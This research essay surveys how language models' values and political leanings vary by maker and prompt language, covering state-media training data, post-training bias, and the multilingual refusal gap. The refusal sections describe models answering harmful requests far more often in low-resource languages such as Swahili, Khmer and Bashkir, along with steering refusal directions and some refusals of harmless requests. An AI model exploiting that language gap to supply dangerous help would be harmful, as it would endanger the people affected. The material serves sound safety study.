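In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that a model's maker has little effect on its values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", then gave 23 models pairs of these and asked which event they preferred. They repeated the questions and reversed the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first.

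They then looked for a single scale of value, or utility, that would reproduce a model's choices. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

$$\Phi(z), \qquad \text{where } z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns a difference into a probability. The model picks *x* half the time when *z* is 0 and 84% of the time when *z* is 1.

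Larger models' preferences fitted a utility scale better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples of options formed a cycle, with *a* preferred to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. Mazeika and colleagues compared every pair of models using cosine similarity and found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had more similar utilities, even across model families. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven prompt languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean.

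Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes this convergence, much as it may cause models to develop similar representations. But they tested only chat models, so similar post-training could explain it equally well. Comparing models before and after post-training would help to decide between these explanations.

As with the alignment of representations, a high overall similarity can hide the disagreements that matter most. Suppose two models both give an asteroid strike a utility of −3, a fall in world poverty +3 and a free kayak +0.5, but one gives a carbon tax +0.4 and the other −0.4. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, although they take opposite sides on the only item that people argue about. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this objection by also testing models on 150 proposals for American policy, and most models clustered closely there too. The method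 does detect large disagreements. When a model answered as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

Forced choices may create preferences that a model would not otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but this kind of preference vanished when Khan and colleagues let the model decline to choose. Models with no clear preference often choose "A" every time, so Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, which turns this pattern into an even split. Averaging doesn't help if a model slightly but consistently favours one option and would decline to choose if allowed.

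Later work mostly confirms that the scales exist but casts doubt on what they predict. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models, most of them Chinese, and predicted 94% of held-out choices, but these preferences did not work as incentives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study in which models' stated values were almost identical, and much more alike than people's, but often did not match their behaviour. The form of the question matters too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences, such as how much that person would pay for a flight or a hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, though the questions were about a user's preferences, not the model's own.

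Surveys suggest that the shared preferences are closer to some people's than to others'. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models, prompted in English, with about 50,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models agreed most with richer and more educated people and with those from more Western European countries. Their scores did not divide clearly by the maker's home country. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored about 0.61 for agreement with respondents, between those of the American companies OpenAI (0.58 and 0.59) and Anthropic (0.70 to 0.75). The French company Mistral had one model at 0.71 and another at 0.58.

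### How models describe political figures

Differences between makers become much easier to see once researchers subtract what the models have in common. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues did this for descriptions of 3,991 political figures. They tested 19 models, each in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supports.

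The researchers first gave a model a neutral request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model the description it had written and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". This method is closer to ordinary use than a survey is, so it avoids some of the unreliability of survey questions. They also labelled the people described with 61 political tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag. Finally, they subtracted the average for each tag and the average for each language, leaving only relative differences.

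Chinese prompts produced relatively favourable descriptions of pro-China figures, and Russian prompts did the same for figures sympathetic to Russia or the Soviet Union. English, French and Spanish prompts gave similar results to each other, with higher ratings for supporters of human rights, equality and minority groups. Grouping the models by their makers' region produced broadly similar divisions. The effects of prompt language and maker's region added up, and American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did.

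Models from the same country also differed when answering in the same language, so prompt language cannot explain those differences. In English, Google's Gemini rated figures with progressive social views more favourably than xAI's Grok did. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to supporters of the United States and Europe, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was relatively favourable to supporters of China and Russia.

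The regional comparison is harder to interpret because models support different languages, so each region's average may cover a different mix of languages. Some of the Arabic and Russian models were also far smaller than the leading American ones. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, but they suspect that both training text and companies' design choices matter.

These findings are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*, because two models can rank a long list of outcomes in nearly the same order and still describe the same dissident differently. In the carbon tax example, subtracting the two models' average would remove their agreement on the asteroid, the poverty and the kayak, and leave only their disagreement.

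### Where a "neutral" text falls in sixteen languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of prompt language and choice of model on the same scale. Eleven models from nine companies in five countries wrote about 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral.

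One English prompt asked for a news article about climate change that focused on mitigation, "supporting environmental policies". A neutral prompt used a word such as "regarding" instead of "supporting". Amayuelas and colleagues converted every passage to a vector and trained a simple classifier to separate that cell's "for" passages from its "against" passages. They then applied the classifier to the neutral passages:

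$$s(x) = 2\,\sigma\!\left(x^\top \hat{\beta}\right) - 1$$

Here *x* is the vector of a neutral passage, $\hat{\beta}$ holds the weights the classifier learned, and *σ* converts the result to a probability that the passage argues in favour. If that probability is 0.7, the passage scores 0.4. A score of 1 means the passage looks just like the arguments in favour, and −1 means it looks just like the arguments against. The average over the ten neutral passages is the cell's neutral point. The researchers did this with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.

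Since the model writes the arguments for both sides, nobody has to decide what counts as left-wing or right-wing. But the position of its neutral passages can also shift because the arguments on either side change. If a model writes milder arguments against immigration in Thai than in English, its neutral Thai passages may look closer to the "against" side even if they have the same content as the English ones.

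Amayuelas and colleagues then divided the variation among its sources. The table adds together all the terms that involve the choice of model.

| Source of variation | Share of all variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between passages in the same cell | 88.0% |
| Language alone | 1.0% |
| Language in combination with topic | 6.4% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% |

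The last four rows make up the systematic part, which is 12% of the total. Language accounts for 7.4 of those 12 points (62%) and the model for 1.4 (12%), which gives the headline result that language matters about five times as much as the model. If anything, this comparison overstates the model's effect, because the model's share includes cases in which a particular model reacts unusually to a particular language.

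The other 88% comes mainly from how the researchers worded each request. That share hardly changed when they removed randomness from the models' word choice, so a user who rephrases a question may see a larger shift than one who changes language. The five-to-one ratio also depends on the study's choice of languages and models. Amayuelas and colleagues chose 16 languages from nine families, but most of their models were mainstream commercial ones. Including regional models like those in Buyl's study might have increased the maker's share.

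The effect of language depended heavily on the topic. The next table shows some neutral points averaged across the 11 models, where zero is the topic's average across all languages.

| Topic | English | Arabic | Japanese | Chinese | Portuguese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.52 | +0.71 | −0.96 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.31 |
| Healthcare | −0.70 | −0.13 | +0.22 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.21 |
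| Public transport | −0.23 | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.81 | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| AI regulation | +0.01 | −0.11 | +0.49 | +0.14 | +0.17 | −0.44 |
| Education | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.22 | +0.54 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Neutral passages about democracy were closer to the case against it in Japanese than in any other language, but Japanese passages about AI regulation leaned toward the case for it. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so applying one correction per language would not remove the differences. Thai and Swahili came close, leaning against on 12 of the 14 topics (scores below zero). These scores don't show that either language is conservative, because the "for" side means something different for each topic.

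If the differences reflected the values of each language's speakers, they should match what those speakers tell pollsters. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points with answers to the World Values Survey and found no significant correlation on any of 11 topics, though with only 16 languages, the test could easily have missed a moderate one. They also checked whether languages clustered by civilisation, using the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into blocs such as Western, Islamic and Sinic. Spanish most closely resembled Russian, and Greek resembled Chinese. Across 330 ways of doing the analysis, the clusters typically matched Huntington's blocs about as well as chance would predict.

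Language also did not matter significantly more for topics that the researchers had classed in advance as value-laden. It explained 8.1% of the variance on value-laden topics and 7.1% on technical ones. The gap between Chinese and Portuguese on public transport was among the largest in the study, though few people would attribute it to different values.

Translation might explain some of these differences. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompt phrases into each language once, and all 11 models received the same translations. If the Japanese phrase for "opposing" is unusually mild, every model's Japanese results will shift in the same direction. An automated check flagged possible errors of this kind in 29 of the 225 translated words for supporting, opposing or neutral stances. Swahili had the most phrases flagged for review.

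To estimate the size of the problem, Amayuelas and colleagues compared neutral passages whose prompts used different synonyms in the same language. Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, while changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. A different translation would have to move the neutral point much more than a different synonym does to explain the whole language effect. But it could well explain part of it, since translation changes the rest of the prompt too. A second, independent set of translations would show how much of the effect comes from translation.

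### State-scripted news in the training text

The best evidence that training text causes differences between languages comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They argue that governments that control their media have shaped commercial models, not necessarily on purpose, because AI companies train on whatever text is freely available online. They base this on six studies, the first five about China.

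Researchers first collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and about 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset of web text, for long passages with the same wording. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company could not remove most of this text by blocking those sites.

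AI companies don't publish their full training data, so in the second study, Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for traces of the same text. They gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of the Chinese web. Their training data probably included these phrases, but that alone doesn't show that the phrases affected the opinions the models express.

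In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested for such an effect by changing the training text. They took Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and further pretrained separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or ordinary Chinese web text. All the copies then received the same kind of English post-training. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Other state news had a smaller effect, and web text had the smallest.

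The shift was largest in Chinese, but English answers also moved. So did answers in Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, which share some written characters and therefore some tokens with Chinese. We would expect this pattern if a model stores some of what it learns in a form that all its languages can use, and some in a form tied to the language of the text. The result is causal for Llama 2 and held in Llama 3.1, but commercial models learn from far more text in a different order, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in them.

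In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which answer came from which prompt. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time, so Chinese answers were not more positive about everything.

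With a language model as the judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The difference between languages grew with model size, which is evidence against the idea that it will disappear as models improve. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese. A model that only tailored its answers to a presumably Chinese user would probably be less likely to praise North Korea than one that had learned from Chinese state media.

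The fifth study found the same pattern in questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The sixth extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English where the press was less free, but showed little difference or were slightly more critical in the local language where it was freer. This is only a correlation, and countries with a free press also differ from the others in wealth and in how much people write online.

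The commercial models in these studies are now old, so Waight and colleagues maintain a website where they repeat the memorisation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country study using models that were new when the article appeared. They report that the results held, though the site's written summary includes figures only for the original models.

### What makers add in post-training

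A company can strengthen, weaken or reverse what a model learned from text. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small models before and after post-training. They wrote scenarios about disputes between two unnamed countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft. They then filled in the names and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. To check that a model really favoured one country, they also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably.

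Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China or mildly unfavourable to it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most clearly after post-training, when its log-odds of siding with China rose from −0.15 (nearly even) to +2.91 (about 18 to 1). Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would guess from their maker's home country, but that could easily happen by chance with so few models. Qwen was the only one of the four Chinese models that ended up clearly favouring China.

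Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias starts in post-training, but their data don't rule out a contribution from the training text. Even before post-training, all seven models leaned more towards China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81 in log-odds, although one barely answered in the required format. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may fail to reveal a bias from pretraining. In Waight's experiment, the effect of the scripted news persisted after post-training in English. It seems likely that pretraining supplies different associations in different languages and that post-training then changes how strongly they show.

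Prompt language had a less consistent effect after post-training. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven models further towards China, but made Qwen less favourable to it. Mistral's model was unfavourable to France in English and slightly favourable in French. This result is rather uncertain, because Mistral was the only French company in the study and its model often did not follow the multiple-choice format in English.

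### How makers can agree while languages differ

Most large developers train on many of the same English web pages and many of the same Chinese ones, but the English pages differ from the Chinese pages. Suppose two companies' models rate a government at 40 and 42 out of 100 in English, and at 60 and 63 in Chinese. The ratings differ by two or three points between companies and by about twenty between languages, even though neither company intended any difference.

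If the differences between languages come from shared text, they should follow the same pattern in models from different makers. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas and colleagues predicted each model's pattern across languages and topics from the average of the other ten. The correlation was 0.61, and they estimate that it would be about 0.9 without the noise from using only ten passages per cell. Models therefore converge even in how they vary between languages. But shared translations would produce the same agreement, so this doesn't prove that shared text is the cause.

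The explanation still fits fairly well with the strong correlation between GPT-4o's utilities across seven languages. Text in every language presumably portrays poverty as bad and asteroid strikes as worse. Differences between languages in how text portrays one government or one policy would barely lower a correlation over hundreds of outcomes.

The maker matters most when it chooses unusual training text or trains the model to take particular positions. That may be why Qwen stands out in Bladon and Bent's results. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, is another example. It was an outlier in Buyl's study when prompted in French and Spanish.

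A fuller test would train several models on the same English text but different Chinese text, then give them all the same post-training. If their Chinese answers diverged while their English answers stayed close, the difference in Chinese text would be the cause. Waight's third study is a small version of this test that uses further pretraining instead of training from scratch.

### Differences in values and differences in fact

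Many of these results concern what models say is true, and a model can change its factual claims without changing its values. When Waight and colleagues asked their models in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the one trained further on ordinary web text said yes. The one trained on scripted news denied it and called China a democratic country, but the two models might still rate democracy as equally important.

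They might also agree on how China chooses its leaders and still give opposite answers, because the scripted articles use "democracy" for a system that most English writers would not call one. The models would then differ on what counts as a democracy. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could ask both models whether Chinese voters can replace the ruling party at an election, whether a country where they can't may count as a democracy, and whether it is good for a country to be a democracy. Different answers to the first question would point to a disagreement about facts, to the second a disagreement about the concept, and to the third a disagreement about values.

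Buyl's descriptions of political figures raise the same problem. Suppose a model mentions an activist's human rights prize in English and her criminal conviction in Chinese. The Chinese description will seem more negative even if the model would condemn the conviction as unjust in both languages. Giving the model the same facts in each language before asking for a judgement would remove this difference. Any remaining difference in its judgements would be better evidence about values.

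Bladon and Bent's scenarios come closer to that, because only the countries change and the story stays the same. If a model's answer excuses China for shooting down an aircraft but condemns Japan for the same act, nothing in the story justifies the difference. The difference could still come from a belief about which government is more likely to be telling the truth. The preferences in *Utility Engineering* depend least on disputed facts, since the model only has to choose between two outcomes. They also vary least between makers and languages. So the political differences between languages may come more from models' factual beliefs and their use of words such as "democracy" than from what they rank as good or bad.

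## Why does a model refuse a request in one language and answer it in another?

Developers do most refusal training in English. If a multilingual model's languages share concepts in its middle layers, what it learns about dangerous requests in English should largely carry over to Swahili, but in practice the protection is uneven. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that the model was about three times as likely to produce harmful content when prompted in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users had no intention of misusing it.

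Aziz and colleagues call this difference the multilingual refusal gap. They gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Khmer, less than 0.1%.

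| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Individual languages vary a good deal around these averages. Llama refused only about half of the harmful requests in Korean, even though Korean is not a low-resource language. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of the harmful requests and 39.8% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

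### Failing to recognise harm, or failing to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised the harm but still not refused. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal states to tell which happened. The distinction matters because a model that can't recognise harm in Khmer needs to learn more about Khmer, while one that can may need only a small adjustment.

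Aziz and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages by subtracting the average internal state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then used it to score requests in all 23 languages.

They summarised the results using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including several in which the models rarely refused.

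AUC can be high even when a model refuses few requests, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a refusal depends on how high a score is. In the invented example below, a model refuses any request that scores above 4.5.

| Case | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | AUC | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.94 | 4 harmful, 1 harmless |
| Every score four points lower | 1, 3, 4, 5 | −3, −2, −1, 2 | 0.94 | 1 harmful, 0 harmless |
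| Only harmful scores four points lower | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.56 | 1 harmful, 1 harmless |

In 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless English request, the harmful request scores higher, so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. Lowering every score by four points changes none of these comparisons, but it puts three of the four harmful requests below the threshold. Moving the threshold to 0.5 would restore the English result. If only the harmful scores fall, the two groups overlap and no threshold works well.

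The models that Aziz and colleagues studied seem to lie between these two cases. Harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages, but most still scored above harmless ones. Adding the harmfulness direction to a model's internal state made it refuse more often. Low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones, as expected if their harmful requests started with lower scores.

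They also built a classifier to decide which requests needed this addition, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only to 12.7%. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but the model answered even with the direction added, so a misplaced threshold can't explain them.

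In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also favour the view that models understand such requests but fail to refuse them. They found that models refuse harmful requests more reliably in languages that share with English more of the internal connections involved in refusal.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The harmless requests in Aziz's study were ordinary instructions that did not resemble the harmful ones, so a classifier could separate the two groups by topic or phrasing without detecting harm. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) therefore repeated the test with harmless requests worded like harmful ones. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program uses the same verb as a question about murder.

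They trained a classifier on the model's internal states for English requests only, then applied it to translations into nine other languages. The table gives the AUC for some of these languages in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Clearly harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
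| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, gave similar results. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself deteriorates in low-resource languages. If they are right, adjusting the threshold worked because even a weak signal is enough to separate harmful from harmless requests in easy cases.

Poor translation is an obvious alternative explanation. To check it, Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions matched the originals about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. But this check could miss the most relevant kind of error. If translation software renders "kill" literally, the question about a frozen program may become a strange question about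 killing, and translating it back would restore the English "kill" and hide the mistake.

The number of tokens per word could also matter. Qwen's tokenizer used about eight tokens for each English word's worth of Telugu and about one for Chinese, so the signal might weaken as it spreads over more tokens. When Balani and Panda accounted for this, the effect of a language's resource level was no longer statistically significant. But Hindi needed about as many tokens as Amharic and lost much less, and nine languages are too few to separate the effect of token count from that of resource level.

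It's also possible that the models distinguish these requests in Amharic in a way that a classifier trained on English can't detect. Training a classifier on Amharic requests would test this. For now, the two studies together suggest that models usually detect when a request in a low-resource language involves a dangerous subject, but are much worse at identifying whether the request itself is dangerous.

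### Is the refusal direction universal?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compared 14 languages. They calculated a refusal direction in almost the same way as Aziz's harmfulness direction, but they left out harmful requests that the model did not tend to refuse, and chose the layer at which the direction affected refusals most. This direction therefore probably mixes recognizing harm with deciding to refuse.

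Refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel, and a direction from one language changed refusals in the others. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced its answers to harmful requests to zero in most languages. The main exception was Yoruba, where they fell from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues claim only that the direction is universal across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses reliably.

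One proposed explanation for the refusal gap is that the model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. The silhouette score measures this separation on a scale from −1 to 1, and is higher when requests lie close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22. But weak separation by this measure can't be the whole explanation, because Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, yet Llama answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and fewer than 4% in German.

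Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

| Language | Harmful requests refused | Refused after adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | – | 0.356 |
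| Belarusian | 75% | 99% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 12% | 59% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 8% | 57% | 0.065 |

The English direction helped in all three languages, though much less in Bashkir and Tajik. The Belarusian direction also had a strong effect in English and Tajik. The Bashkir and Tajik directions transferred poorly and did not work as expected even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that universality is "graded rather than binary".

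She also concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail for every language, but her figures don't quite support this. On her scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible effect), the Tajik direction works out to about 0.6 in Belarusian and 0.3 in English. The poor results may also come partly from the method. If the calculation uses only harmful requests that the model tends to refuse, a language with few refusals leaves few examples to average. The main comparison also used layer 30, but the Bashkir signal resembled the English one most in layers 35 to 40, so the model may process refusals in Bashkir in later layers.

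Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found still less in common between English and four African languages: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests, then rewrote them to suit local speech and culture. For each language $\ell$, Oppong and colleagues calculated how much of the English refusal signal remained:

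$$\text{retained} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}}$$

Here $r$ is the average state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. If, along the English direction, harmful requests score 10 points above harmless ones in English and 1 point above them in Hausa, then Hausa retains 10% of the signal. Eleven of the 12 combinations of model and language retained less than 10%, with both the literal and the localised requests. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained about 27%.

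These results are hard to reconcile with Aziz's high AUC scores, which also covered Amharic and Swahili. A small gap between harmful and harmless requests can still separate them if scores within each group vary little, but for half of the combinations, the literal requests had a negative score, meaning harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones. The studies may disagree because they used different requests and layers, and because Aziz's direction came from ten languages instead of English alone.

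Oppong and colleagues suspect that models understand the requests but fail to connect them to refusal. They point out that the literal and localised versions had very similar internal representations (cosine similarity 0.95 to 0.996), but a model could represent both versions alike without recognising either as harmful. Their better evidence is that Mistral complied with a harmful request by giving a fluent Swahili answer. It could hardly have answered so well if it had misunderstood the request.

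### Does refusal training in English protect other languages?

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) varied the language of the training. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started with versions of two Llama models that answered most harmful requests, and trained them to prefer the refusals. The table gives the percentage of test requests that received a harmful answer. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

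| Languages in the refusal training | Training examples | 70B model, higher-resource languages | 70B model, lower-resource languages | 8B model, lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.17 | 68.69 | 58.99 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.17 | 9.06 | 3.29 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.59 | 5.18 | 3.85 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.17 | 2.86 | 2.89 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 5.98 |

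English training largely carried over to lower-resource languages, where the 70B model's average rate of harmful answers fell from about 69% to 9%. But with English training alone, the rate was still 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all twelve languages nearly closed the gap.

The twelve-language mixture also contained 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of the improvement may come from more training. That can't explain all of it, because six times as much training in higher-resource languages still left 5.18%. Spreading 2,889 examples across all twelve languages would give a fairer comparison with English.

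The 8B model doesn't fit the pattern. It gave fewer harmful answers in lower-resource languages after English-only training than after training on all twelve languages. It also became much less likely to reply in the language of the request, especially in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If it often switched to English, the refusals it had learned in English may have helped. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which Krasnodębska and colleagues tested without further training, almost always refused in English whatever the language of the request, and gave harmful answers no more than 2% of the time. A fairly small model can evidently provide good protection across languages, at least European ones, though a refusal in English doesn't much help someone who can't read it.

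### Who decides what is harmful, and what counts as a refusal?

Most of these studies translated English requests by machine, so they tested whether models apply English-language categories of harm in other languages. Aziz and colleagues also used IndoSafety, a collection that Indonesian speakers translated, edited and extended with local concerns such as regional separatism and religious sensitivities. Without intervention, the three models refused only 6% to 16% of its requests. The models' makers may never have meant them to refuse some of these requests. A model that discusses separatism freely in both English and Indonesian is applying the same standard in both languages, even if many Indonesians would choose a different one.

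Language models generated RefusEU's requests rather than translating them, and the requests follow 14 categories from a Meta safety classifier. RefusEU's developers acknowledge that synthetic requests may miss cultural nuances.

The refusal counts also depend on automated judges. People who checked 600 of the labels in Aziz's study agreed with the judge, GPT-4o-mini, 92.5% of the time. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labeled an answer a refusal and the person had not, so the true refusal rates in low-resource languages may be somewhat lower than reported. Wang and Ivanova translated answers into English before automated judging, which adds another source of error.

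Oppong and colleagues avoided automated judges because models' responses in African languages often contained repeated text, the wrong language or corrupted script. A model that repeats a request in Twi hasn't refused it, but it hasn't helped anyone do harm either, so the refusal gap doesn't directly measure how much dangerous help people receive. Apart from Krasnodębska's 70B model, the models in the main experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and the gap may be smaller in the larger models that most people use.

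### Do value directions carry over between languages?

Refusal reflects only a small part of what developers want a model to value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, tradition and benevolence. They calculated each direction as the difference between the model's average activations for English answers that expressed the value and for answers that did not.

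They then added these directions to Qwen2.5-7B while it answered a values questionnaire in five languages. On a six-point scale, the model's score for the corresponding value rose by an average of 1.86 in English, 2.13 in Spanish, 2.05 in French, 1.37 in Chinese and 1.29 in Korean. The English directions also worked on translated dilemmas in which two values conflict, with only a moderate loss of effect. A general tendency to agree with statements could explain some of the increase on the questionnaire, but little of the effect on the dilemmas.

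Transfer from another language also seems to work. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, directions for Chinese social values, learned from Chinese text, raised the corresponding scores in all five other languages tested. The paper describes this as partial sharing, which seems right.

Han's experiments covered only languages with a fair amount of training text, so they can't show whether value directions weaken in Amharic or Bashkir, as refusal directions seem to. The experiments also measured only how strongly a model expresses a value. A model could give security more weight in both English and Korean but count different things as threats in each language.

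## If two languages can be translated, do they share value concepts?

Every English–Korean dictionary has an entry for "threat", so it is tempting to conclude that speakers of the two languages share the concept. A more ambitious argument reaches the same conclusion without dictionaries. If value words refer to real features of the world, a capable model should discover those features whatever language it learns from. In steps, the argument is:

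1. The world has natural groupings, which exist whoever is looking.
2. Capable learners find these groupings.
3. Value words refer to such groupings.
4. Therefore a value word picks out the same thing for every capable learner.

This argument is convincing for "water", because the same liquid exists everywhere, anyone who needs to drink will notice it, and a chemist can settle doubtful cases. The premises are much less obviously true for "privacy" or "respect".

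### Does the world come in natural groupings?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth combines the first two premises in his natural abstraction hypothesis, where an abstraction is a summary that leaves out detail. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he argues that for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits in a summary much smaller than a full description. He also argues that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and that many kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones.

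A gear, for instance, consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one only needs to know the angle the gear has turned. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth uses a box of gas to explain why the other details don't help. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time those speeds are useless for prediction. Only quantities that collisions don't change, such as the total energy and the number of molecules, are still useful. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to use those quantities, because the physics of the gas determines which ones remain useful, whoever is observing it.

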